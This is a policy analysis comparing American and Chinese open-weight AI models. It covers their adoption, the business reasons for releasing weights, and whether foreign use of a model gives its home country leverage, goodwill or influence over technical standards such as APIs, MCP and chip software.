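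Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found a much smaller difference. American and Chinese researchers engaged with Chinese open models at broadly similar rates. The study counted references to models, including those in papers that test Qwen alongside a dozen others, so Dunivin's measure better reflects a choice to use a particular model. Jin and colleagues also searched American patents and found almost no mention of Qwen or DeepSeek, though they suspect that companies use these models and prefer not to say so in a legal document.

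### Why Chinese companies publish weights and most American ones don't

Chinese developers have too few advanced chips to serve everyone who wants their models. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot presented Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and stopped taking new subscriptions three days later because it had run out of computing capacity. It planned to publish the weights within days. A company that can't serve more customers itself gives up little by letting others host its model. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) adds that open weights give Chinese chipmakers a model to design for.

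American export controls may have encouraged China's open-weight strategy. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese programmers copied open-source AI projects much more often in the weeks around major American restrictions, while American programmers hardly changed their behaviour. This is only a correlation, and China had official policies favouring open-source software well before the controls tightened.

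Publishing also builds a reputation quickly. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models?* points to the attention DeepSeek received, which other start-ups would like when seeking investors and staff. Alibaba can hope that people who build on Qwen will also rent its cloud servers. Low prices also hurt competitors. In *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026) list the wish to undermine American companies' revenue as one of their five explanations.

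The Chinese companies do expect to be paid. DeepSeek took in 475 million yuan (about $70 million) in the first seven months of 2026. Its service for programmers had a gross margin of 83%, though the company as a whole lost money. For Moonshot, publishing Kimi K3's weights is partly a way to sell through other companies' data centres. The model's licence requires hosting businesses with more than $20 million in revenue to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026). Nolan reported that in early talks, Moonshot asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of what they earned from K3.

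For OpenAI and Anthropic, most of these reasons weigh against releasing their best models. Both companies are already famous and have customers who pay high prices for access. If either published the weights of its best model, any cloud company could sell the same model without recovering the cost of training it. The developer would also lose the ability to monitor use. Lambert wrote in his newsletter, *Interconnects*, that very few businesses have a real financial reason to build open models.

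The American companies that do release open-weight models mostly sell something else. DeepLearning.AI, an online education company, observed in *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big* that Nvidia gains when more programmers build on models tuned for its chips. OpenAI and Google publish some models but keep their strongest ones closed.

Chinese companies may not always be allowed to release their best models either. Cheung and Wang found that officials in Beijing were moving towards a system that would let developers release basic models freely, require a security review for frontier models, and keep the most sensitive models inside China. If Beijing enforces this, foreigners will have fewer free substitutes for any models American developers withhold.

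### The American open-weight models

American developers released more open models in the second half of 2026 than they had for some time. Capelouto (2026) noted in *The West's open-source AI race kicks into high gear* that several Western companies released open models in one week around the start of October.

| Family | Developer | Terms or contents | Evidence of strength or use |
|---|---|---|---|
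| Ergo | Amazon | Weights available since 1 December 2026 | Highest-scoring American open-weight model |
| Nemotron | Nvidia | Weights and much of the training data | In OpenRouter's top nine in late November 2026 |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | Large hosting businesses need a separate agreement | One of the main American releases of 2026 |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | Apache 2.0, a permissive licence | Most-downloaded family member has 68 million downloads |
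| Gemma | Google | Apache 2.0 since Gemma 4 | About a tenth of new derivatives in the year to March 2026 |
| OLMo | Allen Institute for AI | Weights, data and code | 15 million downloads from August 2025 to March 2026 |

IBM's Granite and Microsoft's Phi are also American, and the start-up Thinking Machines Lab released a notable model in 2026. But according to Hugging Face figures that Nolan cites, the largest and most capable open model in almost every month of 2026 came from a Chinese laboratory.

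*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models trail closed ones. It compares the date of each open model's score on an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis with the date a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 points, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. By this measure, Ergo was about six months behind the frontier and three months behind Kimi.

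Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind the closed frontier when it came out in 2024, compared with 175 days for Ergo. The closed laboratories may have stronger models that they have not released, which would make all of these gaps larger than they appear. Other methods give similar results for open models in general. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used the length of the tasks that models can complete to estimate a lag of about 4.4 months.

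### Would equally good American models win?

The Brookings commentary *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (August 2026) argued that people everywhere adopt the best models regardless of origin, so American open-weight models as good as the best Chinese ones would "experience wide global adoption".

History gives this some support. France's Mistral dominated open-weight use until Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, and Chinese developers took the lead after DeepSeek released V3 and R1 and Alibaba released Qwen3. Lambert and Brand found that the best Chinese open models overtook the best American ones in tests in December 2024, several months before Chinese models led in downloads. They suggest that a small lead in quality can turn into a large lead in use because people default to the best model. Aubakirova and colleagues also found that traffic jumped when developers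 released strong open models, and that it stayed high afterwards.

Meta's decline also fits the idea that Chinese models fill a gap. Llama had 37.4% of open-model traffic on OpenRouter in January 2025, but by August, after the release of Llama 4 in April, no Llama model was in the monthly top ten. Yet Alibaba's Qwen had begun to win programmers away in September 2024, when there was no gap to fill because Llama 3.1 was two months old and close to the frontier.

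American models have done well in places. Lambert and Brand devised a score for comparing models of similar size, the Relative Adoption Metric:

RAM = downloads of the model after *t* days ÷ downloads of the tenth-ranked model in its size class at the same age

A score above 1 means a model is on course for the top ten of its class. Half a year after release, the larger version of gpt-oss, with 120 billion parameters, scored about 20. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super scored 17 after a week and 11 after two months. DeepSeek's V3.2 stayed below 1.

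These scores show that American companies can still attract users to open models. They are weaker evidence of how American models fare against comparable rivals, because there were few other models in the size class. By May 2026 gpt-oss-120b had 38 million downloads, while the runner-up, an older Mistral model, had 6 million. Most of the Chinese flagships have more than 250 billion parameters and compete in a larger size class, where Z.ai's GLM-5 also reached a score of 20 after a month.

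The word "best" is a bigger problem for the Brookings argument, because many users choose cheaper models over the strongest ones. The four most-used models on OpenRouter in late November were all cheap "Flash" versions, none of them their country's strongest. Another Brookings piece, *Why Washington fears China's open source AI*, attributes the spread of Chinese models to low prices and free downloads, even though they trail the best American ones. Buyers of American models economise too. In Ramp's data, Claude Fable 5 made up 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic, and Kharazian concluded that most businesses would not pay extra for the best model when a cheaper one was good enough.

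Alibaba's Qwen models have succeeded in large part because they range from very small to very large. The Qwen3 series alone has 66 models, so a programmer with one graphics card and a company with a data centre could both find something suitable. An American developer that offered only a trillion-parameter model, however good, would have nothing for the programmer. Habit also affects which models people use. Llama 3.1 8B, released in July 2024, was still the most-downloaded model of its size in May 2026, long after better ones had appeared.

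Some users would not switch to an American model even if it were better. Dunivin's results suggest that Chinese institutions strongly favor Chinese models, whether because of language, price or easy access. For other users, a more modest version of the Brookings claim seems right: American open-weight models of equal quality would find many users abroad if they were also cheap, came in useful sizes and were regularly followed by new versions.

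### Displacement or addition

An American open-weight model can gain many users without drawing all of them from Chinese models. If ten million people adopted one, some would otherwise have used Qwen, but others would have paid OpenAI, kept an old Llama model or used no model at all.

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, and by March 2026 its open models had 79 million downloads. Over the same period, China's lead over the United States in total downloads grew from 23 million to 428 million. The lead might have grown even faster without gpt-oss, but the totals are not evidence that OpenAI took many users from Alibaba.

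A falling market share can also look like displacement when there is none. OpenRouter handled 7.18 trillion tokens in one week of November 2025 and 210 trillion in the equivalent week a year later. By then three American models together processed 19 trillion, more than twice the whole platform's total a year earlier, so American use had grown even though the American share had collapsed. A single week's change in traffic may not show that American models are winning users back. In that same week of November 2026, traffic to the American models in the top nine rose by almost 30% and traffic to the Chinese ones fell by 7%, but DeepSeek's leading model grew by 16%, and the membership of the top nine can change from one week to the next.

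Following the same customers over time would be more informative. OpenRouter records which account sends each request, so its analysts could check whether accounts that used a Chinese model for programming moved that work to a strong American model after its release. They would need a comparison group, such as accounts whose tasks the new model could not do. If use of Chinese models fell in the first group and held steady in the second, that would be good evidence of displacement. Download data allow a rougher test of whether, after an American release in one size class, downloads of Chinese models of that size grew more slowly than downloads of Chinese models of other sizes.

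A sudden withdrawal of American models can also test the claim about gaps. When the export-control order of June 2026 took two American models offline, their users had to find a substitute quickly. If many of them moved to Chinese models and stayed there after access returned, the claim would be much stronger. Chinese models' share among American companies on OpenRouter reached a record a few weeks later, but this followed months of growth that price alone could explain. Fable 5, one of the two models taken offline, also accounted for only a small part of Anthropic's business traffic.

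The switches journalists have described were from hosted American models to Chinese open-weight models. Thomson Reuters adapted a Qwen model for document review, which had previously run on Claude. Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, used to customise closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but built its newest model on Kimi K3. The start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, and its chief executive told CNBC that this saved millions.

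These companies wanted a model that was cheaper or that they could adapt for a special purpose, and a good American open-weight model might have kept them from switching to Chinese ones. But Harvey could already have used gpt-oss or Nemotron, and it preferred a stronger Chinese model. An American open-weight model good enough to win such customers back would also appeal to businesses that now pay OpenAI and Anthropic. If those businesses switched, American open-weight models would gain users without taking any from Chinese developers.

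## How foreign use of American models could become national influence

A foreign company's choice of an American model over a Chinese one makes the United States safer only if it brings American developers money, gives Washington power over other governments, or helps American technology improve. Just Security's *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power* states the broad hope that the country whose models become the basis for AI elsewhere will collect the commercial returns and gain lasting influence, but it grants that downloads alone do not produce revenue. Most of the proposed benefits depend on whether the foreign user buys hosted access or downloads the weights.

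### Money for research and demand for chips

American companies lead in hosted access, which brings in money directly. In December 2025 people visited ChatGPT about 5.7 billion times and DeepSeek 451 million times, according to figures USCC analyst Ngor Luong compiled for *Two Loops*. Luong also cites a RAND estimate that American models received 93% of visits to language-model sites in August 2025. Many visitors pay nothing, but Aubakirova and colleagues found that demand on OpenRouter was not very sensitive to price and that many customers would pay extra for quality or reliability, so American developers don't have to match Chinese prices to earn money abroad.

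Those earnings cover only part of the cost of research. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that most frontier developers carry more debt relative to income than companies in almost any other industry would tolerate. Foreign sales presumably help them keep borrowing. Those sales come mainly from rich customers. A German bank contributes more to an American laboratory's budget than a ministry in a poor country does, but advocates of release worry more about losing the ministry.

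A developer usually earns nothing when someone downloads its weights and runs them privately. Other American companies may still profit, because the user needs chips or a cloud service.

Demand for American chips, however, depends very little on which country the model comes from. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, says Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. He also cites an estimate that puts 2026 production at the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips for the United States and between 62,000 and 160,000 for Huawei. With so few Chinese chips available, a hospital in Manila that adopts Qwen will probably run it on American hardware, just as it would an American model.

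That could change if China makes enough chips to export. Jason Hsu, also writing for Hudson, argues that export controls push Chinese developers towards domestic chipmakers, and that the popularity of their open models encourages an entirely Chinese stack. The best free model might then run best on Huawei's chips. Small models are easier to run on such chips because they don't need the most advanced hardware.

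American cloud companies are in a similar position to Nvidia. The European Commission said in 2026 that Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud businesses appeared to benefit from "lock-in effects and high switching costs", as CIO Dive reported. A customer can run a Chinese open-weight model on either company's servers, but still pays an American company to use them.

### Cutting users off and watching what they do

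Advocates of an American-led AI alliance also hope that foreign dependence will give Washington leverage. This idea usually draws on *Weaponised interdependence*, by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019). They argue that global networks tend to develop hubs, because newcomers connect to whatever already has the most connections, and that a state with authority over a hub can use it against others in two ways. It can deny them access, which they call the chokepoint effect, and it can collect the information that passes through, which they call the panopticon effect.

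Either effect requires a hub that others can't easily avoid. The state also needs physical or legal control over the hub, and domestic laws and agencies that let it use that control. Farrell and Newman show why this last requirement matters by comparing two networks. The first is SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks arrange international payments. When the United States and its allies agreed, they could read SWIFT's records and shut banks out of it. The second is the internet, where the United States had legal authority under a programme named PRISM to make technology companies hand over records about foreigners, but had no comparable means of making them cut other countries off.

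Hosted AI models now seem to meet the legal requirements for both effects. The main developers are American companies, and since the US government can demand foreigners' emails from such companies, it can presumably also demand their chatbot histories, if the companies have kept them. The export-control order of June 2026 gave the government the power to exclude, which Farrell and Newman had found it lacked over the internet.

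It is much less clear that any model is a hub. A bank needs SWIFT because other banks use it, but a hospital gets the same help from Claude whether or not other hospitals use it. Farrell and Newman cite the oil market as an example of trade that is hard to weaponise because it has many suppliers and no single point of control. For routine work such as summarising documents, the market for models looks more like the oil market than like SWIFT.

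A model well ahead of all others gives its home country a different kind of power, that of a sole supplier over buyers who need its product. Farrell and Newman attribute this idea to older theories of trade. The power disappears when a substitute arrives. By Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open-weight model trails the best closed models by about three months, so a country that lost access to the newest American model could expect a comparable one within months. The delay would hurt some users more than others. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to frontier models is becoming part of national cyber defence, where a few months may matter a great deal.

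The June order showed that Washington could cut off its allies, but not that it could win concessions by threatening to, because Washington apparently issued the order in response to cyber risks, not to anything the allies had done. Farrell and Newman expected such power to weaken with use. When the United States excluded the Chinese company ZTE from its supply chains, China's government seriously reconsidered its reliance on foreign chips. Farrell and Newman thought defections by American allies would do more damage, since allies can more easily build alternatives.

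Allies did react in 2026. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) quotes Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney, who blamed the disruption on "overreliance on certain models" and said it was never good to have only one option. AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng wrote in *Open platforms beat power plays* that the order had set off discussions of AI sovereignty in many capitals. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* sensibly concludes that American leverage will last only while the gap in capability is large and allies trust the terms of access enough to stay.

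Open weights produce neither of Farrell and Newman's effects. A user can run them without connecting to the developer, and as Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* points out, no central source of data fully shows where people use them. This independence is a large part of their appeal. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that programmers in Jakarta, São Paulo or Nairobi won't commit to technology that officials in Washington can turn off. If that is right, open weights are most likely to win over users who want to escape American leverage, and will let them do so.

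### A health ministry's choice

A health ministry in a middle-income country might want software to summarise patients' records and draft referral letters in the national language. It could pay for a hosted American model, or install an American or Chinese open-weight model on its own servers. The choice determines what the supplier's government could do later.

| The ministry's choice | What that government could see | What it could stop | What it could change |
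|---|---|---|---|
| American hosted model | Any requests and answers the company keeps, through a legal demand | The whole service, at short notice | The model's behaviour, through orders to the company |
| American open-weight model on the ministry's servers | Nothing from ordinary use | Later versions, technical support and sales of more chips | Later versions only |
| Chinese open-weight model on the ministry's servers | Nothing from ordinary use | Later versions and technical support | Later versions only |

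The hosted model would probably be the most capable and the easiest to set up, but the ministry would have to send patient data to a foreign company and plan for what to do if the service stopped. Woodward and Rogoyski advise smaller countries to seek control over where models run, who holds the data and how officials use them. They think smaller countries can achieve this, but can't train frontier models as fast as the leaders. A ministry that followed this advice would probably choose open weights, and might keep a hosted service for work that does not involve patients.

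Once the ministry has decided to run the model itself, the American and Chinese options look almost the same in the table, because either government would gain very little leverage from the ministry's use of its country's weights. Advocates of release often describe the spread of Chinese open weights as a gain in power for China. If they mean leverage over existing users, their own explanation of why people like open weights counts against that claim. They would need to show that Chinese weights carry some hidden risk, that widespread use shapes technical standards, or that the first download leads to something else.

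Foreign use of a model would most plausibly lead to influence through a continuing relationship with its developer. A ministry that uses the model will want better versions, and may hire the developer's engineers to adapt it to the ministry's records system. If the developer is Alibaba, those engineers may recommend Alibaba's cloud for the next project. The developer's government could then threaten to withhold later versions or support, which would inconvenience the ministry but leave its current system working. The ministry also can't assume that the next version of Qwen, Alibaba's model, will be free, since Beijing may restrict exports of its best models.

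The answers also change if the ministry rents its servers. If it ran Qwen, a Chinese model, on Amazon's cloud, Washington could order Amazon to end the service and could perhaps demand any records Amazon held, while Beijing could do neither. The United States would then have more power over this ministry than over one that ran an American model on its own machines.

Governments that worry about dependence should pay at least as much attention to who owns the data centre as to who made the model. A package sold through the American AI Exports Program could give Washington considerable leverage over the buyer even if the model were open-weight. To limit that leverage, the buyer may insist on owning the hardware.

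### How hard it is to change models

Foreign dependence is worth less to Washington if customers can easily switch suppliers, and there is good evidence that some can. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) used OpenRouter data and found that new models gained most of their initial users within weeks. Applications commonly used several models at once, so developers could shift work between models without rebuilding the application.

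Fradkin's results suggest that customers see real differences between models, since some new releases took users from competing models while others mostly attracted new users. OpenRouter's customers probably switch models more readily than customers elsewhere, because OpenRouter exists to make switching easy and a company that expects to stay with one supplier has little reason to use it.

Surveys suggest, however, that large organisations would find it hard to switch AI suppliers. IBM and Oxford Economics questioned 1,000 senior executives in 16 countries between February and April 2026, and 71% said it would be difficult to change their main AI supplier or model, according to IDM's *AI Vendor Lock-In Now a Business Continuity Risk*. Zapier, which sells software for connecting applications, surveyed 542 American executives. eCommerceNews' *Zapier survey warns of AI vendor lock-in in enterprises*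 (2026) reports that 74% said losing their main supplier would disrupt daily operations or stop their organisation from functioning. Yet 89% also believed they could switch within a month, which the survey suggests was too optimistic.

IBM and Zapier both sell products to companies that fear dependence on one AI supplier, so neither had a reason to understate the problem. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, also found that switching costs were rising. Its *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* reports that many of OpenAI's large customers still used the company's older models because they worked well enough. That may reflect inertia more than lock-in, since a company with no reason to switch may still be able to when it finds one. Lindy, for example, moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek.

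Zapier also argues that the difficulty often comes from how an organisation has built its systems, not from the model. Our imaginary ministry might spend months moving its records, rewriting its instructions and checking that a new model does not confuse two drugs with similar names. It could do this much faster if it had designed its software to work with more than one model.

This suggests that suddenly withdrawing a hosted model could do real harm for weeks or months, while a lasting restriction would mostly lead customers to rebuild around an alternative. A threat to withdraw access would be weaker still, because it gives customers time to prepare. Customers seem more locked in to a cloud provider than to a model, because switching providers also means moving their data and all their other software.

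Switching models also takes effort for users of open weights. A company that has fine-tuned Llama on its own documents must repeat much of that work to move to Qwen. But this gives Llama's developer no power over the company, because the company can keep running its old copy for as long as it has the machines.

### Goodwill and cultural influence

Some analysts expect open weights to earn the United States goodwill even if they give it no leverage. Political scientists call the ability to attract others without coercing them soft power. Daniels and Dohmen (2026), in *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, compare the two governments' AI action plans and examine how developers in each country use open models to gain influence. They recommend more support for American open models, a recalibration of export controls, and incentives for companies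 to publish under permissive licences. The incentives address a weakness, since a licence that restricts large businesses is less generous than one that lets anyone use the model for any purpose.

Their case rests largely on what the two governments and their companies are trying to do. Some of the background comes from *China's Soft Power Tools and Whether They Work* (Daniels, Repnikova and colleagues, 2025), in which five specialists assessed different parts of China's foreign outreach. Daniels argued that China wanted to embed its technology in the developing world, where polls suggest that people are more optimistic about AI, and that it combined free models such as R1 and Kimi K2 with diplomatic support for poorer countries in talks on AI governance. This is good evidence of China's strategy, but showing that the strategy works would require evidence that people who use Chinese models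 come to think better of China, or that governments that adopt the models become more willing to side with Beijing.

There are reasons to expect a modest effect. Gardels, in *China's Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*, finds it paradoxical that a closed society offers open models while the United States mostly sells closed ones that cost more and are harder to adapt. Foreign programmers have presumably noticed this contrast, and the June shutdown can't have improved their opinion of American AI. Hosted services can also earn goodwill, since hundreds of millions of people know and like ChatGPT, but the supplier can lose it very quickly.

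Most people who benefit from an open-weight model never learn its name. A lawyer who uses Harvey's newest model may not know that it is based on Kimi K3, so any gratitude will go to Harvey. The programmers who chose Kimi do know, and their good opinion may bring customers and recruits to its developer, Moonshot, but it is much less likely to affect foreign policy.

Cultural influence could go unnoticed, because a model's answers reflect its developer's choices about how to treat history, politics and manners. A hosted model applies those choices to every user, and the developer can revise them. Users of an open-weight model may train those choices out, or adapt the model to local conditions so thoroughly that little of its original character remains.

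### Feedback from users

Widespread use can also improve the product. When a developer hosts its model, it can see where the model fails and use that information to train the next one, if its privacy terms allow. Competitors do not have this information, so it gives the developer an advantage that grows with its number of users.

Luong describes two feedback loops in China's AI strategy, one digital and one physical. In the digital loop, people adopt a free open-weight model and publish improvements to it, which attract more people. DeepSeek, for example, trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen to reason more like its own R1 model, and said the result could outperform OpenAI's o1-mini. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, adapted another Qwen model to write video captions, and in late 2025 that small model was the most downloaded on Hugging Face.

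In the physical loop, factories and logistics companies collect data as they use AI, and developers use that data to improve the models. Luong's example is a factory in Guangdong that used cameras and AI to inspect its products. It cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saved more than a million yuan (about $140,000) a year. Luong argues that small models suit such work, citing Nvidia researchers who estimate that these models cost a tenth to a thirtieth as much as frontier models. Luong also argues that American controls on advanced chips do little to stop this use of AI.

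The evidence for the digital loop is solid, but other countries can benefit from it as well as China. An American company can download ByteDance's captioning model and learn from it, and a Chinese company could do the same with a foreign adaptation of Nvidia's Nemotron. A country that publishes popular models gains from outsiders' work on them, but so do its rivals. It may still gain more than they do, because its own engineers know the original models best.

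The Guangdong factory is weaker evidence for the physical loop. It shows that AI saved the factory money, but not that the factory's data improved Qwen or any other widely used model. A manufacturer might well prefer to keep such data from its competitors. Luong reports that Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, complained that China's high-quality data are "fragmented and scattered". Luong also notes that open models have not yet clearly brought Chinese companies a larger share of the market for applications such as chatbots.

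The physical loop also depends very little on foreign users. Most of the data would come from factories in China, and Chinese law limits how much of it can leave the country. If Luong is right, the American response would be to get AI into more American factories. Foreign downloads of an American model would contribute to the loop only if foreign manufacturers agreed to share what they learned.

### Adoption in America's own economy and armed forces

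Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has made the best-known case that the spread of a technology matters more than its invention. His argument concerns general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which can raise productivity in almost every industry but only after many ordinary businesses have learned to use them. That takes decades and requires engineers throughout the economy as well as a few brilliant laboratories. In an early 2026 interview with the South China Morning Post, reposted as *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding called the contest between China and the United States a "diffusion marathon".

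Ding (2024), in *China's AI Implementation Gap*, doubted that China was winning the race to adopt AI, because its limited adoption of earlier information technologies suggested that progress with AI would be slow. Microsoft's estimates for late 2025, which Luong cites, put AI adoption at 28.3% in the United States and 16.3% in China, although the data for China were less complete. Beijing has since made AI diffusion an explicit priority. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers were aiming for a useful general-purpose technology rather than artificial general intelligence.

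People often cite Ding in support of broad release, and his argument favours making good models cheap and easy to get in the United States. Hosted access and open weights both help. A small manufacturer in Ohio can start using a hosted service right away, while a hospital with strict privacy rules may need weights it can run itself. Neither needs the newest frontier model, and keeping the strongest models from the public for a few months would probably have little effect on a competition that lasts several decades.

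Ding's argument gives much less support to the idea that foreign use makes America powerful. If Indonesian companies adopt an American model, the productivity gains go mainly to Indonesia. If Chinese companies adopt American open weights, the gains go to China, whereas an American developer could refuse to sell those companies hosted access. Ding (2023) said in Senate testimony that his reasoning applied especially to economic competition and less to other ways AI might affect national security.

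Open weights also help the armed forces, as Meta's work with defence contractors showed. A developer can achieve much the same by supplying a closed model's weights under contract. But publication spares small contractors the negotiation and lets engineers practise at home on a model they will later use in classified work. Neither benefit depends on foreign use of the model.

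## How widely used models shape technical standards

Supporters of broad release often predict that the country whose models spread will set the rules for everyone's AI. CNAS's *Open Source AI* (2024) argued that whoever builds, maintains or controls the world's open-source AI would have powerful influence. In 2026, Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* made a similar claim about standards, and Hsu warned in *America's AI Debate Keeps Returning to the Same Key Question* that China would be "writing the rules of the next tech boom". Jared Dunnmon made the case at length in a January 2025 paper, *A Fork in the Road for AI's Linux Moment*, and the Action Plan expressed a milder form of this hope.

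In these arguments, "standards" can mean technical conventions, such as the format in which a program sends a question to a model. It can also mean formal documents that bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) negotiate and publish, or norms about what a model should say or refuse to say. Wide use of models has clearly shaped technical conventions, but there is much less evidence that it has shaped formal standards or norms.

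### Interfaces and agent protocols

A program sends requests to a hosted model through an application programming interface (API), which specifies details such as how to label the question and identify the paying customer. OpenAI designed its API for its own customers, but ChatGPT's success drew programmers to the format, and other suppliers copied it. BentoML's *OpenAI-compatible API*, a guide for programmers, calls it the de facto interface for language models, although OpenAI never formally defined it as an industry standard. TanStack's *OpenAI-Compatible Adapter* lists DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Nvidia among the companies that accept it. According to Modular's *Anthropic-compatible API*, many applications similarly adopted Anthropic's format as Claude became popular, especially through Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers.

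These are the best examples of wide use creating a standard in AI, and both began with closed models and hosted access. OpenAI's format was widespread well before the company published gpt-oss in August 2025. A developer can therefore influence such conventions without publishing its weights.

The same is true of protocols for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks using other software. Without a shared protocol, connecting 10 models to 1,000 tools would take 10,000 connectors, one for each pairing of model and tool. With a shared protocol, it would take 1,010, one for each model and each tool. Anthropic published such a protocol, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024. A year later, the Agentic AI Foundation (2025) counted more than 10,000 MCP servers, the programs that make a tool or database available to agents. By then, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot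 supported the protocol. Chinese companies used it too. TechEdt's *Chinese tech companies race to expand AI services using new open-standard protocol* describes a server from Ant Group that lets agents make payments through Alipay.

In December 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which belongs to the Linux Foundation, an American nonprofit. The Agentic AI Foundation's eight founding top-tier members were all American companies, and The Stack reports that each paid $350,000 for influence over strategy, budget and new projects. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced in February that Huawei and Lenovo had joined one tier down, and it added Alibaba at the same level in August. American companies still seem to have the most say over MCP, but their Chinese competitors can use it freely and now help govern it.

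China is also writing its own agent standards. In June 2026 it released seven guidance documents on how agents should identify themselves, find one another and use tools. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) argues that MCP and Google's A2A protocol have not produced a consensus and do not fully meet the industry's needs. Under the Chinese scheme, a registration service checks each agent and gives it a unique identity code, and two agents must verify each other before they interact.

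A government can override a de facto standard within its own market. Chinese officials plan to make the codes for AI agents mandatory after trials, according to *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026), a bulletin from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. An American company's agent might then need a Chinese code to operate in China, even if MCP were popular everywhere else.

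### Chip software

Most AI programmers write for Nvidia's chips using CUDA, the company's programming platform. A model's weights can run on many kinds of chip, but they run fast only after engineers have tuned the surrounding software for that chip. For years, engineers did most of that work on CUDA. Even Chinese developers relied on it almost exclusively, according to the Hangzhou Municipal Government's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from Nvidia* (2026).

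Advocates of American open models fear that a popular Chinese model could break this habit by running best on Chinese chips. DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026, was a partial test of that fear. Developers usually let Nvidia and AMD try a major model before its release. *DeepSeek made its upcoming 4.0 model available for performance testing* reports that DeepSeek instead gave Huawei a several-week head start. Within hours of the release, Huawei announced that its whole line of Ascend computing clusters supported V4, and that its chips had been used for part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller version. The South China Morning Post described how Huawei's engineers had adapted CANN, the company's equivalent of CUDA.

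Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Reuters that DeepSeek's popularity in China had encouraged Huawei to optimise the model for its own hardware, which made it easier for Chinese companies to build entirely on domestic technology. But Su thought DeepSeek's models performed about as well on Nvidia's chips as on Huawei's, which gives foreign buyers little reason to choose Huawei. Because the weights are public, Nvidia's engineers can start optimising for them on the day of release, so any head start from such work lasts only weeks.

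Huawei would also need many more chips to spread its software abroad. DeepSeek said the larger version of V4 could cost up to 12 times as much as Flash because the company was short of high-end computing power.

Beijing has struggled to create a common alternative to CUDA through a standards committee. Chinese experts are working on ten standards for AI chips and computing, one of which would give programmers a single way to write software for chips from different makers. According to SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026), the response to the draft of that standard was overwhelmingly negative because many major chipmakers could not meet its requirements.

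Hsu proposes that American developers respond by making the best open models run best on American and allied chips and publishing the tools needed to run the models. The proposal offers a clearer reason to release open weights than a general hope of setting standards, because Nvidia and other American companies would sell the chips.

### Formal standards

*What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards* (Sheehan and Feldgoise, 2023) explains that in formal standards bodies, engineers, researchers and sometimes officials propose a text, debate it for 18 months to three years or longer, and then vote or reach a consensus. It adds that companies are usually free to ignore the result. A popular model could give its developer an advantage in this process, because a committee may adopt a convention that programmers already use. The developer will also have practical experience to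 draw on when writing a first draft, and Sheehan and Feldgoise note that early drafts often have an outsized effect on the final text.

Chinese experts are prominent in SC 42, the AI committee that ISO shares with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) counts more than 100 of them. They chair two working groups, have led six published standards and are leading five more, including guidance on the risks of generative AI. Money and staff explain China's position better than the popularity of Alibaba's Qwen models does. Staff from Alibaba's cloud business contribute to the generative AI guidance, but two of the six published standards date from 2021 and 2022, before Alibaba released its first Qwen model. Sheehan and Feldgoise report that the Chinese government subsidises companies for each proposal they submit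 and helps some of them with the drafting.

A large delegation does not necessarily get its way. ITIF (2023), a Washington technology-policy think tank, complained that American officials had mistaken the growing number of Chinese submissions for growing influence. Sheehan and Feldgoise examined 15 comments that American organisations, mostly industry associations, had sent to the government about Chinese participation. Only one described a case of undue influence, though some organisations may have kept quiet for fear of a backlash in China.

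The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, is easier to influence because its members are governments. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards* relayed a 2019 Financial Times report, based on leaked documents, that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video monitoring. Developing countries often adopt ITU standards as policy. Chinese companies may also be shaping ITU standards for AI agents. The four contacts listed in ITU's *Signalling and protocol considerations on networking for AI-agent collaboration* (2026), an early draft, are all from Chinese telecoms companies. None of these companies makes any of the widely used models, so their influence has little to do with model adoption.

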